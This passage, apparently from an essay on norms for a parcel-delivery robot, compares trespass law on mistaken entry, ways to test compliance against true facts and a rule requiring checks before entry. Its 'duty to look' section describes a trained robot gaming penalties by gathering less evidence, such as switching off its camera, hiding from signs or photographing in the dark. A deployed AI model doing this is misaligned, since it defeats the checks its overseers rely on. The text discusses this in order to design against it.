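| Knowledge-based duty | Stay out if you know that this is so. | no duty to stay out |
| Default obligation | Stay out if you justifiably believe that this is so. | no duty to stay out |
| Epistemic ought, counting only violations | Stay out unless you know that this is not so. | must stay out |
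| Expected utility | Stay out if the risk of a trespass outweighs the benefit of the delivery. | depends on the probabilities and costs |

The coin puzzles also affect which action a norm should mention. "Do not trespass" resembles the obligation to win, because a robot that can't tell whether a room is private can knowingly avoid trespassing only by never entering an unfamiliar room. The same robot can always knowingly obey "do not drive through an unmarked door".

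### Mistakes in the law of trespass

The law uses the facts to decide whether someone has committed a civil wrong, and usually considers what they knew when deciding punishment. The clearest statement of this is in the American Law Institute's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land*, an excerpt from a draft summary of US law prepared for a vote of the Institute's members in 2021. The draft did not yet represent the Institute's position.

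Under the draft, people are liable for civil trespass if they intend to be on land that someone else possesses and have no permission or other authorization. They do not have to know that the land is someone else's, so a walker who honestly misreads a boundary is liable. But the intention has to concern the place, so intending to throw a ball is not enough if it lands somewhere the thrower did not intend. A robot whose wheels slip over a threshold is like the ball, and a robot that drives in because it missed a sign is like the walker.

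The draft also covers people who intentionally cause a thing to enter, which could include a company that sends a robot into a room. The company's intent is less clear if the robot chose the route itself.

Criminal trespass typically also requires that the defendant knew they lacked permission or acted "with reckless disregard for lack of permission", so the same entry can be a civil wrong without being a crime. What the person knew can also affect the remedy in a civil case. According to the draft, someone who made a reasonable mistake about a boundary has to pay for the damage, but not the punitive damages that many jurisdictions allow for deliberate trespass. A court would also be less inclined to order someone to remove a building they had put over the boundary by mistake.

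*Trespass to Land*, an older article on North Carolina law, reports that mistake is no defence there either, but that a statute apparently limits the damages for mistaken entry to the actual loss. Australian law also makes no exception for an honest and reasonable belief, though such a belief may affect the damages. Jurisdictions differ more over accidental entry, and some impose liability only if the person was negligent. In England and Wales, simply entering someone's land is usually not a crime.

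A designer can copy this division by recording two things about each entry, whether it broke the norm given the facts and whether the robot acted reasonably given its evidence:

| | Evidence suggested public | Evidence suggested private |
|---|---|---|
| Room was private | violation, possibly excused | violation without excuse |
| Room was public | no violation | no violation, but a fault in the robot |

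The bottom right case is easy to overlook because nobody complains. Suppose a robot trained with penalties but without a filter drives past the prank sign into the library. It has wronged no one, but it will also drive past real signs.

### Testing against the facts

A compliance log that the supervisor writes from its own labels isn't enough to fill in this table because, like Neufeld's violation reports, it omits every violation that the labels miss. In Pacuit and colleagues' terms, the log is a local history, but whether a violation occurred depends on the global history.

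Improving a detector can make the log look worse even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that, at the thousand doorways of the earlier example, a robot without a filter enters 18 of the 180 private places where it has no invitation. A detector that recognises half of the private places records 9 violations, while one that recognises 95% records about 17.

Testers therefore need another way to find out the facts. In a simulation, they can read them from the program's variables, as Li and colleagues did when they scored trained agents with the true labels. In a building, they can use the tenancy records, ask the occupants or set up doorways themselves, for instance by taking down a sign or withdrawing an invitation by phone. The source has to be independent of the robot's sensors, because an inspector who sees only the robot's photographs won't know about the fallen sign either.

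It also matters which cases the testers check. In the earlier example, 1.6% of the robot's permitted entries were trespasses. If the testers checked 100 of these entries at random, they would have about a one in five chance of finding no trespass. If they instead sent the robot to 100 doorways that they knew to be private and where it had no invitation, they would expect about seven trespasses and have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding none. The second test works only if the chosen doorways include the difficult ones, with bare doors and ivy, about as often as the robot meets them.

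The log is still useful for judging whether the robot had an excuse, so it should keep the final labels and the evidence behind each verdict, such as the photograph, the result of checking the building plan and the probabilities. An inspector who later learns that the room was private can then work out what the robot should have concluded at the time.

### A duty to look

If permission depends only on evidence, a robot can avoid every violation by collecting as little evidence as possible. It could switch off its camera, or approach each door from the side where the sign is hidden. Training already favours such behaviour when the penalties are based on the robot's own labels.

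Pacuit and colleagues recognise this limit. In another of their examples, a hospital patient has a heart attack, and the hospital can't excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed, because it has a duty to be aware of her condition at all times. They place this duty outside their logic and describe it as the institution's task to set up procedures that ensure its staff find out.

A duty to know something is also hard to write in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* explains a puzzle that Åqvist published in 1967. If a bank is being robbed, the guard ought to know that it is. People can know only what is true, so the guard's knowing about the robbery implies that the bank is being robbed. In standard deontic logic, whatever is implied by something obligatory is also obligatory, so it follows that it ought to be the case that the bank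 is being robbed. In the same way, "the robot ought to know that this room is private" implies that the room ought to be private.

The designer can avoid this result by requiring the robot to know whether the room is private, since this doesn't imply either answer. But the robot can't always find out, so the requirement would sometimes be impossible to meet, like the obligation to win the bet. It is better to require specific actions, such as photographing the door from the front and querying the building plan and the message log. The supervisor's rules could then include

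not checked ⇒ O(¬enter)

where "checked" is a label that the robot's software sets after it has carried out these steps. This label is much easier to get right than "private", because it depends on the robot's own actions. If the label is missing, the supervisor assumes "not checked" and keeps the robot out, so this error is on the safe side. The rule also gives the robot a reason to look, since it can't deliver the parcel inside without checking first.

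Training may still teach the robot to earn the label in the easiest way, such as by taking a photograph in the dark. The designer should therefore accept a photograph only if the detector would have found a sign in it had one been there, and can test this under the same conditions on doors that do have signs. How many checks to require depends on how much effort they take and how much a correct answer matters. A robot that skips required checks resembles a trespasser who recklessly disregards a lack of permission, and has no excuse.

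A photograph of the consulting room door would have shown no sign, but the building plan would probably have listed the room as private. If the plan was wrong too, the robot did everything the rules required, and the person responsible for the plan has to correct it. The robot's entry into the room should still be recorded as a violation, because otherwise nobody may find out that the sign is missing.
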